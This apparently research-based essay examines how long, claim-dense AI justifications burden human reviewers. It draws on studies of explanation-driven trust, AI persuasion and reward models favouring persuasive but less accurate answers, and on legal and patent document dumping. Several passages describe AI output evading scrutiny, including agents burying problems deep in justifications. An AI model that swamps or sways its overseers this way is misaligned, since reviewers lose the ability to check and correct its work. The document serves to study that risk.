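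Six minutes per claim may be too low an estimate for a long file, because it assumes that the effort of checking grows in proportion to length. *NOVA* (2026), a theoretical paper on discovery through AI, suggests the formula $\tau_0 \ell^{\beta}$ for this effort, where $\ell$ is length, $\tau_0$ is a base level of effort and $\beta$ is at least 1. Doubling the length doubles the effort if $\beta$ is 1, and nearly triples it if $\beta$ is 1.5. The formula is an assumption, and the paper gives no estimate of $\beta$ for human readers.

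There are reasons to expect a value above 1 for some kinds of work. Feng and Liu (2026), in *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching*, argue that a reviewer has to reconstruct the author's reasoning before judging it, so the effort grows with the depth of the inferences as well as the length. They think reviewing somebody else's 200-line script takes more focused effort than writing it, though they have no measurements to support this. The number of possible comparisons between claims also grows faster than the number of claims. If the engineer wanted to check whether any two of the agent's claims contradict each other, she would have 1,225 pairs to consider for 50 claims and 19,900 for 200. Nobody would compare them all, so a contradiction between page 4 and page 51 is easy to miss.

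Ma thinks much of the effort of disagreeing comes from prose itself. An author has in mind something like a network, in which evidence supports some claims, those claims support others, and assumptions lie underneath. Prose turns this network into a single line of text. To check it, a reviewer has to find the main claims, which may be repeated in different places and slightly different words, then match them with evidence in an appendix and guess the unstated assumptions. Every new reviewer has to repeat this work. If an AI wrote the text, there may never have been a coherent network to recover.

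### More files than reviewers can read

The engineer has one file to review, but Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, considers institutions that receive many. The number of submissions multiplied by the time each one needs must stay within the time reviewers have. Otherwise, some submissions go unread or all get a shallower reading. Hiring more reviewers helps only for a while if the workload compounds. At 30 percent growth a year, doubling the number of reviewers postpones the overload by 2.6 years. Naito presents this as theory and has not calibrated it against any real institution.

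Naito argues that greater accuracy in AI systems doesn't by itself justify less scrutiny of each submission, because harmful approvals can still rise if there are more submissions. In Naito's example, an agency receives three times as many applications while better screening halves its error rate. Harmful approvals then rise by half, for instance from 10 among 100 approved products to 15 among 300.

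The arithmetic is right, but it leaves out the 285 good products, compared with 90 before. Whether the public is worse off depends on how much a good product is worth and how bad a harmful one is. Naito is thinking of fields where the absolute number of serious failures matters most, which might include drug safety or hospital dosing. The result also depends on volume growing faster than the error rate falls. If the error rate dropped to a quarter of its original level, there would be fewer harmful approvals than at the start.

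The cost model also implies that greater accuracy can lead the engineer to check less. In the files with ten decisive errors, where a two-hour check was worthwhile, 10 out of every 100 changes are bad, and about 3.4 of those get past her. If the agent improves and only 5 changes in 100 are bad, a two-hour check would save her just 1.65 hours. She therefore cuts it to one hour, which finds an error 41 percent of the time and barely saves more time than it takes. About 3.0 bad changes in 100 still get through, so patients get almost none of the benefit of halving the agent's errors. Naito cites evidence that human inspectors miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, so the result could be worse.

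Unchecked work can also make later reviews harder. Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026), in *Managing Verification Debt*, use "verification debt" for the checking that people still have to do before they can rely on a claim. They say an unchecked idea creates no debt until somebody builds on it, as long as everyone treats it as provisional. At the hospital, debt would begin if the engineer approved the change after checking 20 claims and the agent then cited the approved software as an established fact in its next justification. The next reviewer would be relying, probably without knowing it, on 180 claims that no one had checked.

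Mathematics shows how quickly a backlog can form. In 2026, OpenAI published a result on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Many AI agents had carried out the search behind it largely on their own. Celik and Al-Hashimi report that mathematicians were still digesting the lengthy manuscript a month later, when the company released more than 700 further AI-generated manuscripts on 372 families of problems. These were at different stages of verification, and OpenAI later revised or withdrew some of them. Celik and Al-Hashimi concede that research would stop if everything had to be checked before anyone could proceed. They propose that researchers settle the claims that the next important decision depends on, or that a named person accept the risk.

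### Long files that are easy to check

The best objection to the cost model is that length is a poor measure of difficulty. Celik and Al-Hashimi say that length cannot tell us at all how much effort an answer takes to evaluate. A short answer may rest on an assumption that takes days to investigate, while a long summary of familiar material may be easy to assess. Formal proofs are an extreme case. Once a computer has confirmed that a proof establishes its opening statement, mathematicians can judge whether the result is true by checking that the statement expresses the problem they care about, which takes no more work if the proof is a thousand lines longer.

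Brevity can also make a text harder to follow. In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) compared writing by recent AI models with human writing and with paraphrases of the models' own sentences. Most of the advanced models made heavy use of features that slow readers down, such as rare word combinations, relative clauses without "that", and nouns used as verbs ("calendar it"). The researchers suspected that training had rewarded compactness at the expense of clarity, and tested this by training a model with a penalty for length. It learned to choose shorter constructions even where these were less like human writing, and did the same with constructions that had not come up in training. However, the study measured features of the text, not how well people understood it. The problem may also be fixable, since Claude Opus 5.5 did better than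 Opus 5 in 19 of 21 comparisons.

The cost model allows for all this because its condition depends on checking cost, not length. Suppose the agent adds ten pages to its 60, listing the eight decisive claims on which the conclusion depends and linking each to a test the engineer can run in 15 minutes. Running all eight takes her two hours. If this catches a decisive error 90 percent of the time, it saves her 4.5 hours on average, so she will check the longer file but not the shorter one. Ma proposes a similar aid for science, a map of claims, evidence and assumptions to accompany each paper. The author would do extra work once, and every later reviewer would save time. Only a prototype exists so far.

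However, the proponent's list of decisive claims may also be wrong. An agent that got the code wrong because it misunderstood how the software stores a patient's weight may leave that assumption off the list for the same reason. With the numbers above, the engineer's two hours are worth spending only if the list leads her to the error at least 40 percent of the time. She can't tell from the list alone whether it does, and reading the other 192 claims to find out would take the time the list was meant to save.

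Extra pages make it harder for a reviewer to object when she has to read them to find out whether they matter, but they can make it easier when they show her where to look and she has some independent reason to trust them.

Even so, length can affect $D$, the effort of defending a refusal, separately from the effort of checking. Suppose the agent had sent only a three-line note saying the tests passed and the change is safe. Checking that note could take longer than checking the 60 pages, because the engineer would have to design and run the tests herself. But she could send it back in a minute, and few colleagues would ask her why, since the note doesn't meet the burden of production. The 60 pages do meet it, so her colleagues will expect her to say what is wrong with them.

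## Do longer and denser justifications sway the people who judge them?

The cost model explains why the engineer might approve 60 pages without reading them. If she reads some of them, they could convince her whether or not the change is safe. Several recent experiments measured how AI-written explanations affect how readily people accept an answer and how well they tell right answers from wrong ones. An explanation that only makes people more likely to accept an answer helps the proponent but not the reviewer.

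The results depend on whether the researchers varied the presence of reasons, the length of the text or the number of claims.

### Giving any reasons at all

Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, asked 752 people to decide whether to hire fictional candidates, with advice from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the second half of the task, participants could also see a score for how well each candidate's personality fitted the job. The researchers told them that the AI did not have this score and that it mattered more than either of the two scores the AI did have. Each person first decided alone, then saw the AI's recommendation and decided again. People who saw only the recommendation agreed with it 77.3 percent of the time, compared with 81.3 percent for those who also saw a brief version of the AI's reasoning and 81.7 percent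 for those who saw an extensive one.

The extra agreement made people's own knowledge less useful. Seeing the personality scores raised accuracy by 18.2 points when the AI showed no reasoning, but by only 16.2 points with brief reasoning and 15.0 with extensive reasoning. The engineer would be in a similar position if she knew, and the agent didn't, that one ward records patients' weights in pounds. Reasoning also increased agreement slightly in the first half of the task, when participants knew nothing the AI didn't, and there the added agreement made participants a little more accurate.

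An explanation can sway people who don't read it closely. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025), 283 participants predicted whether university students would drop out, then saw a suggestion from an AI that was right 73 percent of the time. Some got no explanation, while the others got highlighting, a bar chart or a written text showing which facts about the student had counted most. When the AI disagreed with a participant's first choice, the text multiplied the odds of switching by about 6.5 compared with no explanation, although the plausible range runs from 2 to 22.

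Yet on 45 percent of decisions, participants spent less than five seconds on the explanation. The researchers hid an instruction to choose the incorrect option in one explanation, and 87 percent of people missed it. This case was easy, and the AI agreed with everyone's first choice, so people had little reason to read on. But a reviewer who already expects a change to be fine has similarly little reason to read on.

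### Making the explanation longer

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) directly tested the effect of explanation length. They used three models that are now old: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini, and Google's PaLM 2. In the experiment on length, 179 people, most with no special knowledge of the subjects, each saw a model's answers to 40 questions and estimated the probability that each was right. The long explanations typically ran 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. A third version, about nine words long, said only how sure the model was and gave no reasons.

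People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in answers with none, and most confident in answers with long ones. The data were 25 times as likely if long and short explanations affected confidence differently as if they had the same effect. The longer text didn't help people spot mistakes. When a right answer and a wrong answer were compared at random, participants had rated the right one higher 54 percent of the time with long explanations and 57 percent with none, where guessing would give 50 percent. The difference between 54 and 57 percent is probably due to chance.

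This seems to conflict with the hiring experiment, in which extensive reasoning produced hardly more agreement than brief reasoning, but the two experiments differed in several ways. In the hiring experiment, the brief version already contained a complete line of reasoning, and the extensive version added two more that led to the same recommendation. The participants also had their own information and had already made a decision, whereas most people in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues had little besides the explanation to base their judgment on. Finally, a rating from 0 to 100 can show a small gain in confidence that would not change a decision to hire.

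Together, the two experiments provide good evidence that giving some reasons increases acceptance, and much weaker evidence that lengthening them increases it further. If the engineer knows the software well, an extra 30 pages may do little to convince her, but they would still add to the work of checking.

### Making more claims

The largest experiments varied what an AI said in a conversation. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 AI models try to change the political opinions of 76,977 people in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation, and the researchers compared them with people who had no such conversation. Each model received one of eight instructions, such as to tell stories, appeal to the person's moral values, or give facts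 and evidence.

Instructions to use facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the instruction was only to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Differences in the number of these claims explained 44 percent of the variation in persuasiveness across all the versions tested.

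Accuracy often fell as the number of claims rose. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts, it made more than 25 claims per conversation, of which 62 percent were accurate. With other instructions it made fewer than ten, of which 78 percent were accurate. So a person heard about 10 inaccurate claims per conversation with the instruction to use facts, and at most about 2 otherwise. The inaccurate claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told another model to make facts up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

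*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) included a condition that limited newer models to roughly the length and speed of expert human debaters, about 55 words every 92 seconds. The models normally wrote 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly. Under the limit, checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and the AI became 4.2 points less persuasive, which removed its whole advantage over debaters who had practised against it.

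The researchers restricted length and speed together, so the result does not show how much each contributed. But it suggests that the total number of claims matters more than their density. Based on the average number of replies, the restricted AI made more than three claims per 100 words and the unrestricted AI roughly two, yet the restricted AI persuaded people less. In a direct comparison, the number of claims was also more strongly linked to persuasion than the number of words.

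They offer several possible reasons. Each claim might persuade a little, a longer list might be more likely to include an argument that appeals to a particular person, or people might take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. Long, rapid messages may also leave less time to think of objections. If so, the AI's effect might fade faster than that of human persuaders, since opinions formed with little thought tend not to last as long. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, but it had kept at least as large a share of its effect as human persuaders had. This fading does little to protect a reviewer, because she approves the change soon after reading about it.

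Participants were also very poor at noticing false claims. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation was almost uncorrelated with their feeling that the other side had lied or made things up.

These experiments measured political attitudes, which seriously limits how well they apply to the hospital case. There is usually no test that settles whether a tax policy is right, and a person may reasonably change her opinion after hearing new facts about it. The engineer, however, can test the software by running it. She can also talk to the agent, not just read the file. In the earlier experiments, a 200-word message from GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points, compared with about 9 for a conversation, so the agent's quick replies to her questions might persuade her more than the pages she started with.

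### Giving reasons on both sides

An explanation can also include the case against its own conclusion. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high-school graduates difficult maths, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, together with answers from the AI model DeepSeek R1. Each person judged eight answers, four of them wrong. The five groups of 25 people differed in what accompanied the answers. One group saw the model's reasoning trace, the text it produces while working towards an answer.

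| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Arguments for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the arguments for and against helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, but in their figures the other explanations seem to have helped too. People who saw no explanation accepted right answers 6 percentage points more often than wrong ones. The gap was 16 points for people who saw only arguments in favour, and about 21 points both for those who saw the full trace and for those who saw both sides.

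The two-sided explanation helped most by making people accept fewer wrong answers, which is the mistake the hospital most needs to avoid. It gave readers some of the objections they would otherwise have had to think of themselves. But the groups were small, and each judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the difference between 58.0 and 46.9 percent is roughly 11 judgements and could be due to chance. The result is promising enough to repeat with more people.

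In the same experiment, people who saw the full trace accepted 9 percentage points more of the right answers and 3 points more of the wrong ones than people who saw its summary. The extra material may have helped them a little, though the summary also differed in wording.

### What makes an explanation look trustworthy

People who choose between explanations may look for the wrong signs. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied 23 experienced quiz players who competed in teams. On one type of question, a team agreed on its own answer, saw answers and explanations from two AI teammates, and then gave a final answer. The researchers measured 57 features of the explanations and checked how well each feature alone predicted whether the AI was right and which explanation the players chose.

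The best predictor of correctness was whether the explanation showed an understanding of what the question was asking, which was accurate 76 percent of the time. Coherent reasoning predicted correctness 72 percent of the time. The players' choices were more closely tied to superficial features. Whether an explanation contained quotation marks predicted their choices 70 percent of the time, and similarity to the question's wording did so 66 percent of the time, although both were weak signs of correctness. Pointing to specific clues in the question was one of the best predictors of both correctness and the players' choices. Longer explanations were not reliably better.

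These are correlations, so adding quotation marks to an explanation might not make anyone more likely to choose it. GPT-4o also rated each explanation's coherence and how well it reflected an understanding of the question, and it may have given higher marks when it recognised the answer as right. The result still gives reviewers reason for caution, because an agent can easily quote the old code on every page, which makes quotations alone weak evidence that it has understood the code.

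Players whose first answer was right gave it up for a wrong AI answer only 1.7 percent of the time, but in most cases where they started out right, at least one of their two AI teammates agreed with them. In the 62 cases where neither agreed, players gave up the right answer 12.9 percent of the time. An engineer who doubts a change that the agent defends is closer to the players in those 62 cases, and she usually has no teammates to discuss it with.

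### From volunteers to professional reviewers

None of these experiments tested professional reviewers who approve or refuse real work. Most participants were online volunteers doing unfamiliar tasks for small payments. The quiz players come closest to experts, but their experiment didn't vary the length of the explanations. Chen and colleagues think specialists may trust their own knowledge more, or may be especially impressed by an AI that uses the language of their field.

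The texts were also much shorter than the engineer's 60-page file, which would contain about 30,000 words. The long explanations in the experiment on confidence had about 100 words, and an unrestricted AI in the 2026 persuasion experiments wrote about 1,900 words per conversation. A file as long as the engineer's could impress a reviewer more than a short one, but it could also annoy her or make her suspicious. To find out, researchers would need to give reviewers the same work, some of it with known errors, with justifications of different lengths.

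In the hiring and exam experiments, participants earned the same bonus for correctly accepting an answer as for correctly rejecting one, so it made sense to accept any answer that seemed more likely right than wrong. This is the preponderance standard, and a hospital should require a higher one. In the exam experiment, 56 percent of the answers people accepted after reading only supporting arguments were right. People might have accepted far fewer answers if a wrong acceptance had cost them ten times as much as a wrong rejection. These experiments therefore don't show how well a persuasive explanation works on someone who knows she should reject an answer when in doubt.

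### How training can reward persuasive explanations

An AI model can learn to write persuasive justifications without anyone intending to deceive. Developers often ask people to compare pairs of answers and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. They then train the first model to write answers that get high scores from the reward model.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that people compare a short, correct answer with a longer one that contains a mistake. They notice the mistake 20 percent of the time and choose the short answer. When they miss it, they choose the longer answer 65 percent of the time because it looks more thorough. The longer answer wins 52 percent of comparisons ($0.8 \times 0.65 = 0.52$). Although people were almost evenly divided, a reward model that predicts their choices correctly will give the longer answer the higher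 score, and training for the highest score will keep favouring answers like it.

In the 2025 political experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change a person's opinion. At every turn, an AI model drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest score. Choosing replies this way increased persuasion by 2.3 points for two versions of the open model Llama 3.1. It also added about one checkable claim per conversation and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points, although the researchers had asked for neither. The effect was smaller for models that their developers had already trained extensively.

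This reward model predicted changes of opinion, and ordinary preference training may work differently, but a comparison of two versions of GPT-4o suggests it can have a similar effect. The March 2025 version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.5 points lower. The researchers attribute the difference to OpenAI's later training, but OpenAI has not published the details, so nobody outside the company can say which part was responsible.

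Clark and colleagues' experiment with a length penalty showed that training doesn't always favour length. Either way, the model learns to produce whatever scores well, which may not help a reviewer find mistakes.

In the exam experiment, the explanations that participants found most helpful did not lead to the most accurate judgments. Participants said that one-sided arguments had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer in 83 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for arguments on both sides and 57 percent for the full reasoning trace. A developer who trained a model on those ratings would teach it to write one-sided arguments. But people judged 58 percent of answers correctly after reading one-sided arguments and 60 percent after reading either of the other two, a difference too small to rank the three types of explanation.

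## What did courts and agencies learn from being flooded with documents?

Courts, regulators and patent offices struggled with too many documents long before an AI agent could write 60 pages in minutes. Their readers are professionals making real decisions, but nobody assigned them long and short files at random, so we can't tell from their experience whether length persuades. Their experience does show how people behave when documents take much less effort to send than to read, and how well some remedies have worked.

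### Thirty boxes in a storage shed

During discovery, a stage before trial in American lawsuits, each side can ask the other for relevant documents. Someone who has to hand over a damaging letter can still hide it among a million harmless pages, a tactic lawyers call a document dump. In *The State of Document Dumping in BC after Acciona*, Nguyen (2026) quotes a Canadian court calling it an abusive practice that inflicts "costs and confusion" on the recipient. Nguyen adds that some parties send too much in good faith because they are trying to meet obligations that seem onerous.

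Rule 34 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, reprinted in FindLaw's *eDiscovery Federal Rule 34*, requires parties to produce documents either as they keep them in the usual course of business or organised and labelled to match the categories in the request. Either way, the recipient should get some structure to search by. Searcy Denney's *Litigation Discovery in the Normal Course of Business*, a law firm's page, traces this choice partly to concern about parties producing documents in "volume or disarray", a phrase from a 1980 American Bar Association report. The firm complains that some manufacturers now use the usual-course option to do what the rule's drafters wanted to prevent.

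In *Flynn v. Love*, Judge Carla Baldwin enforced the rule against plaintiffs who tried to leave the search for relevant documents to the other side. Michael Flynn and Philip Stillman, two lawyers representing themselves, had sued Michael Love and others, who asked for documents about expert work in an earlier lawsuit. Sidley's *E-Discovery Update* (2023) reports that Flynn offered to let the defendants "come and copy" everything he had. Baldwin told him that finding the relevant documents was his job. The plaintiffs then argued that they had done enough by making 30 boxes available in a storage shed, whose location they didn't give, and that copying and delivering the contents would be oppressive. Baldwin ordered them to search their files, organise and label the relevant documents, and identify which request each one answered.

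Flynn's next attempt included PDF files of up to 2,625 pages each. According to Sidley, Baldwin gave him 30 days to do what she had already ordered and made him pay the defendants' legal fees for the motion. She also warned that further failures could lead to the case being dismissed.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada's order in *Flynn et al v. Love* (2023), issued the month before, is even closer to the engineer's problem. Parties may withhold confidential communications with their lawyers, but they must list them in enough detail for the other side to assess the claim. Stillman's list had 2,285 entries. Baldwin had criticised an entry on Flynn's own list that said only "Letter to Jay Cooper with attachments". She held that the plaintiffs had the burden of showing that they could withhold the documents, that even a revised list had failed to do so, and that they must hand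 over everything on it. The defendants had to explain why the list was deficient, but they did not have to disprove each entry.

The engineer would be similarly protected if the hospital treated a justification she cannot check as not meeting the burden of persuasion. But Baldwin ruled about 20 months after first explaining to the plaintiffs what such a list must contain, and few software teams would wait that long.

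Other judges have asked for less. K&L Gates' *Court Directs Plaintiff to Provide a Table of Contents or Index* (2006) describes a plaintiff who delivered scanned documents on CDs. The court required him only to identify the files and say where each one was, not to index every document. But a convenient file format does not replace this kind of guidance. The legal news site JD Supra describes a dispute over about 41,000 pages from two companies named Venture, in which a federal judge accepted the format of the files but still required the companies to organise them.

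### When the recipient asked for everything

Recipients fare much worse in court if their own requests caused the flood. In *Murphy v. Piper*, residents of Minnesota sued the head of the state's Department of Human Services over inadequate care in state facilities. The law firm K&L Gates reports in its summary of the case that the department produced nearly 170,000 documents only weeks before lawyers were due to start questioning witnesses. They came to almost 2.6 million pages, about 72 percent of everything it produced. At a minute per page, one person would need more than 20 years of full-time work to read them. The court imposed no penalty, because the plaintiffs had fought to keep their requests broad. According to an earlier order in *Murphy et al v. Minnesota Department of Human Services et al*, the department had objected to the plaintiffs' search terms as too burdensome, and a judge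 had told both sides to use them anyway.

In *Mills v. Steuben Foods*, a man who accused his former employer of discrimination asked for "all documents" relating to him and received 111,896 pages. He wanted a list showing which pages answered which of his requests. Sidley reports that the judge refused to order one, partly because the man had asked for everything and partly because the employer had already supplied a list of page ranges by category. The judge also faulted him for calling the documents disordered and irrelevant without giving specific examples.

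That last criticism puts the recipient in the engineer's position, since he has to read many of the documents to show what is wrong with them. The criticism is fairer when he chose how many documents he would receive. Similarly, a hospital that tells its agent to document everything has little right to complain about 200 claims, but the engineer who has to read them may have had no say in that instruction.

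K&L Gates' *Trusz v. USB Realty Investors LLC* describes a more practical response. The plaintiff complained that the defendants had dumped 4,004,183 pages on him, and the defendants said his requests were too broad. The court thought the lawyers could have avoided the problem by discussing their search terms. It sent them back to agree on a smaller volume and said that if they failed, it would appoint a special master, an outsider who manages part of a case for the court.

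Courts also limit discovery through proportionality, which requires its cost to be reasonable given what is at stake and what the documents are likely to add. In a price-fixing case against chemical manufacturers, the plaintiffs had received more than 50,000 calendar entries and 5,000 text messages that matched agreed search terms. They then demanded the rest, more than 350,000 entries and 750,000 messages. The judge refused but invited narrower requests based on what the plaintiffs had learned so far, according to Sidley. An engineer could likewise start with a short file and ask for more where it leaves her in doubt.

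But proportionality can also protect the sender of a flood, because once a bad production is finished, the work of redoing it becomes a reason to leave it alone. In the 2025 case that Nguyen reviews, the company Acciona had disclosed 3,903,780 documents to a Vancouver sewerage authority. The authority's software found that only 1,714,099 were unique, fewer than half. The authority asked the court to make Acciona remove the irrelevant and duplicate documents. The judge declined, saying that there was no benchmark for how many irrelevant documents make a dump and that the authority had not shown that repeating the work would be proportionate. He asked both sides to work together on further searches.

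Nguyen thinks it is unclear whether bad faith alone would decide these cases. Nguyen found eight other British Columbia cases that mention dumping, and in six of them the judges supported the accusation. In one, a man had also interfered with documents and failed to disclose important ones, and the court drew an inference against him. In another, a company that disclosed hundreds of thousands of documents was not found to have dumped them, because it had selected them carefully with the help of software and lawyers. Intent is worth considering when deciding on a punishment, but it doesn't change how much the recipient has to read.

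### How common is the problem?

These cases are probably not typical. *A Proposal to End Discovery Abuse* (Lahav, 2018) argues that complaints about discovery rest mostly on memorable examples and surveys of lawyers' general impressions. Lahav prefers a 2009 survey by the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the US federal courts, which asked 2,000 lawyers about a specific case they had recently handled. Median discovery costs were $15,000 for plaintiffs and $20,000 for defendants, or about 1.6 and 3.3 percent of the amount at stake. Costs were much higher in the most expensive 5 percent of cases. A 1998 study found that most civil cases had little or no discovery.

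Lahav concludes that discovery is hardly a significant problem in the federal courts, although she admits that nobody knows how often parties drive up costs on purpose. Her figures measure money, so they can't show how often a decisive document went unread. They also come from lawsuits in which the parties had to pay someone to assemble each production, which may have kept most productions small. She proposes that courts record every discovery request so that researchers can find out how parties use them. Organisations that review AI-written work could keep similar records with little effort, by logging the length of each file, the time the reviewer spent on it, and whether the work later failed.

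She also gives a good reason not to limit discovery too much. When General Motors faced lawsuits over cars that shut down while being driven, the company had identified the faulty ignition switch but did not understand why it was defective. An expert for one of the plaintiffs worked it out. Nobody could have known beforehand how useful the expert's inspection would be, and stricter limits on discovery might have prevented it.

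### Agencies that must consider everything

Wendy Wagner, a law professor, thinks volume does more damage when US agencies write regulations. An agency usually publishes a proposed rule and invites comments from anyone. Wagner's argument in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010) starts from the agency's legal duty to "consider" all the comments it receives, so the agency cannot set one aside for being too long.

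The courts give everyone a reason to submit more. A company that leaves an argument out of its comments on a proposed rule may lose the right to raise it when challenging the final rule in court, so its lawyers include every point they might need, with supporting documents. The agency also expects lawsuits, which gives it a reason to build a large record. No law limits how much people send, sets a standard for its quality, or requires them to sort it first.

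As the record grows, following it takes more time, money and expertise. Groups with small budgets, such as those representing the general public, start to drop out. This makes the problem worse, because their objections had helped the agency separate the important material from the rest. The better-funded participants who remain then have the most influence over the rule. Wagner calls this "information capture" and observes that a participant can win by wearing down its opponents without convincing them.

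In Wagner's account, industries can capture their regulators even when officials are determined to resist and nobody is trying to manipulate them. Earlier theories depended on officials who gave in to pressure or came to sympathise with the companies. Wagner's account also covers a company that contributes to capture by commenting at length only to protect its right to sue. An AI agent told to be thorough probably also over-produces without any intent to manipulate.

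The roles differ from those at the hospital. The agency is like the proponent because it is proposing a change, while the companies that flood it are often objecting. Length can evidently favour either side, depending on who can produce more and who has to respond. The hospital would create the same problem as administrative law if it required the engineer to answer every point in a justification before she could refuse it. The same would happen if it blamed the people who submit the agent's work for leaving things out but never for sending too much.

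Wagner, Barnes and Peters (2011), in *Rulemaking in the Shade*, looked for this imbalance in 90 US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rules on toxic air pollution from industry. They used the agency's records to trace which groups took part before the agency published each proposal, during the public comment period, and after it issued the final rule. They also recorded significant changes to the proposals. They argue that participation was unbalanced at critical but obscure stages, and that this affected the content of the rules.

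Wagner and colleagues recognise that changes in a rule are hard to interpret. They consider whether the EPA might have proposed an especially strict rule because it expected pressure from industry, in which case a later concession would mean less than it seems. They also ask whether the law left the agency much room to change its proposals. A count of participants can't by itself show that long documents drove others away, since groups with little money might have stayed out of technical rulemakings even if every submission had been short.

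Howard Learner, who leads an environmental advocacy organisation, agrees with much of Wagner's diagnosis. In *Comments on Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2011), he confirms that the courts' rules encourage parties to put everything on the record. But he thinks she makes agencies sound too helpless. He says an agency's job is to protect the public, not just to umpire between the parties, and that it can manage its proceedings as trial judges do, by focusing everyone on the most important issues.

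Learner advises advocates facing a flood to concentrate on the points that will decide the outcome rather than answer every argument. He notes that experienced lawyers almost never make more than three points when they argue an appeal in person. This is good advice for someone who already knows which points are decisive, but the engineer often doesn't.

Wagner and Learner disagree most about remedies. Wagner wants courts to defer more to an agency when a wide range of groups took part, and to presume strongly against a party that dominated the whole process and then sued. Learner doubts that courts could easily measure such an imbalance, and expects the reform to take many years. He prefers public funding for groups that cannot afford to participate, which Michigan and Wisconsin already provide in utility cases, or official consumer advocates, which several other states have. These measures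 don't reduce the number of documents, but they pay for someone to look through them for weaknesses.

### Burying a reference in a patent application

Patent applicants can bury evidence against their own applications by disclosing it in a long list of references. A US applicant must tell the patent office about any information she knows of that is material to whether she deserves a patent, such as an old article describing nearly the same invention. Suppose she lists that article as number 312 of 400 references. An examiner with ten hours for the list would have 90 seconds for each reference, compared with 15 minutes if there were only 40.

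If a patent examiner misses a relevant article, having listed it can even help the applicant. Borella and Rich point out on the blog Patent Docs that a patent shows which references the examiner considered, which may help convince a jury that the invention was new in spite of them. In a comment on their post, Dan Feigelson calls this a fiction for large lists, because everyone knows that examiners don't have time to look closely at every item. An AI agent could unintentionally bury a problem in the same way, by mentioning on page 47 of its justification for a change that none of the tests covers infants. If an infant later received the wrong dose, the record would show that the engineer had been given this information when she approved the change.

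The Federal Register's *Setting and Adjusting Patent Fees During Fiscal Year 2025* (2024) describes several ways the US Patent and Trademark Office has tried to deal with long lists of documents from applicants. In 2006, the office proposed requiring applicants who listed more than 20 documents to explain their relevance. It never adopted that rule, and gave examiners extra time instead. By 2024, the extra time came to about 80,000 hours a year, at a cost of $10 million. Most of the money came from fees on patents whose applications had not included long lists.

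Since January 2025, applicants have had to pay a fee for long lists. The fee depends on the total number of items listed over the life of an application.

| Items listed | Share of applications | Total fee |
|---|---|---|
| 50 or fewer | about 87% | none |
| 51 to 100 | about 5% | $200 |
| 101 to 200 | about 4% | $500 |
| More than 200 | about 4% | $800 |

The office wanted the fees to make applicants with long lists bear more of the cost, and it hoped that some would remove irrelevant or repetitive items before filing. It said that many long lists contained such material, and that a few ran to thousands or even tens of thousands of items.

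The fees do little about those extreme cases. At $125 an hour, $800 pays for about six and a half hours of an examiner's time, or less than 12 seconds per item on a list of 2,000. An applicant who has already listed 201 items can add another thousand for free.

The patent office charges differently for the numbered claims that define what a patent covers. Each claim above 20 costs $200, so the total fee rises with the work of reviewing them. According to the Federal Register, the office has raised its fees for extra claims several times in 20 years and considers this very effective, and 83 percent of applications in 2023 had no extra claims. Other things may have contributed to the decline in extra claims, but charging for each one at least gives applicants a reason to stop adding them.

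Borella and Rich object that applicants face much worse penalties for disclosing too little. If a court finds that an applicant improperly withheld an important reference, it can make the whole patent unenforceable, and the applicant's lawyer may face professional discipline. Lawyers have therefore long advised, "when in doubt, cite it". Suppose one more reference would raise the fee from $500 to $800, and the patent is worth $1 million. Paying the extra $300 makes sense if leaving the reference out creates even a 3 in 10,000 chance of losing the patent.

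The office replies that the law has never required applicants to disclose irrelevant or marginal information, and that the courts now apply a stricter test, based on whether the office would have refused the patent had it known of the withheld information. This is correct but probably won't reassure many applicants, because they have to decide what is important years before a court might disagree with them. The fee is too small to make them submit less, though it does make them pay part of the cost of handling the extra documents.

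Borella and Rich also suggest ways to pay less. Applicants could cite one long product manual instead of several shorter documents, because the office counts items, not pages. They could also tell the firms that search for earlier inventions to report only the most relevant results, since applicants only have to disclose what they know about. This would shorten the lists, but the examiner might never learn of an important reference. A hospital that limited the number of claims in a justification could expect similar behaviour, such as packing several claims into one sentence or skipping checks because reporting them would take up space.

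### Who pays, who can refuse, and whether intent matters

| Setting | Who pays for the reading? | Who can refuse the material? | Does intent matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US lawsuits | Mostly the recipient | A judge, who can make the sender organise it properly | Not for breaking Rule 34, though it may affect the penalty |
| US regulations | The agency, and any group that wants to keep up | Nobody | No |
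| US patents | The patent office, with a contribution from applicants who send long lists | The office, if the fee or a statement about the fee is missing | Not for the fee |

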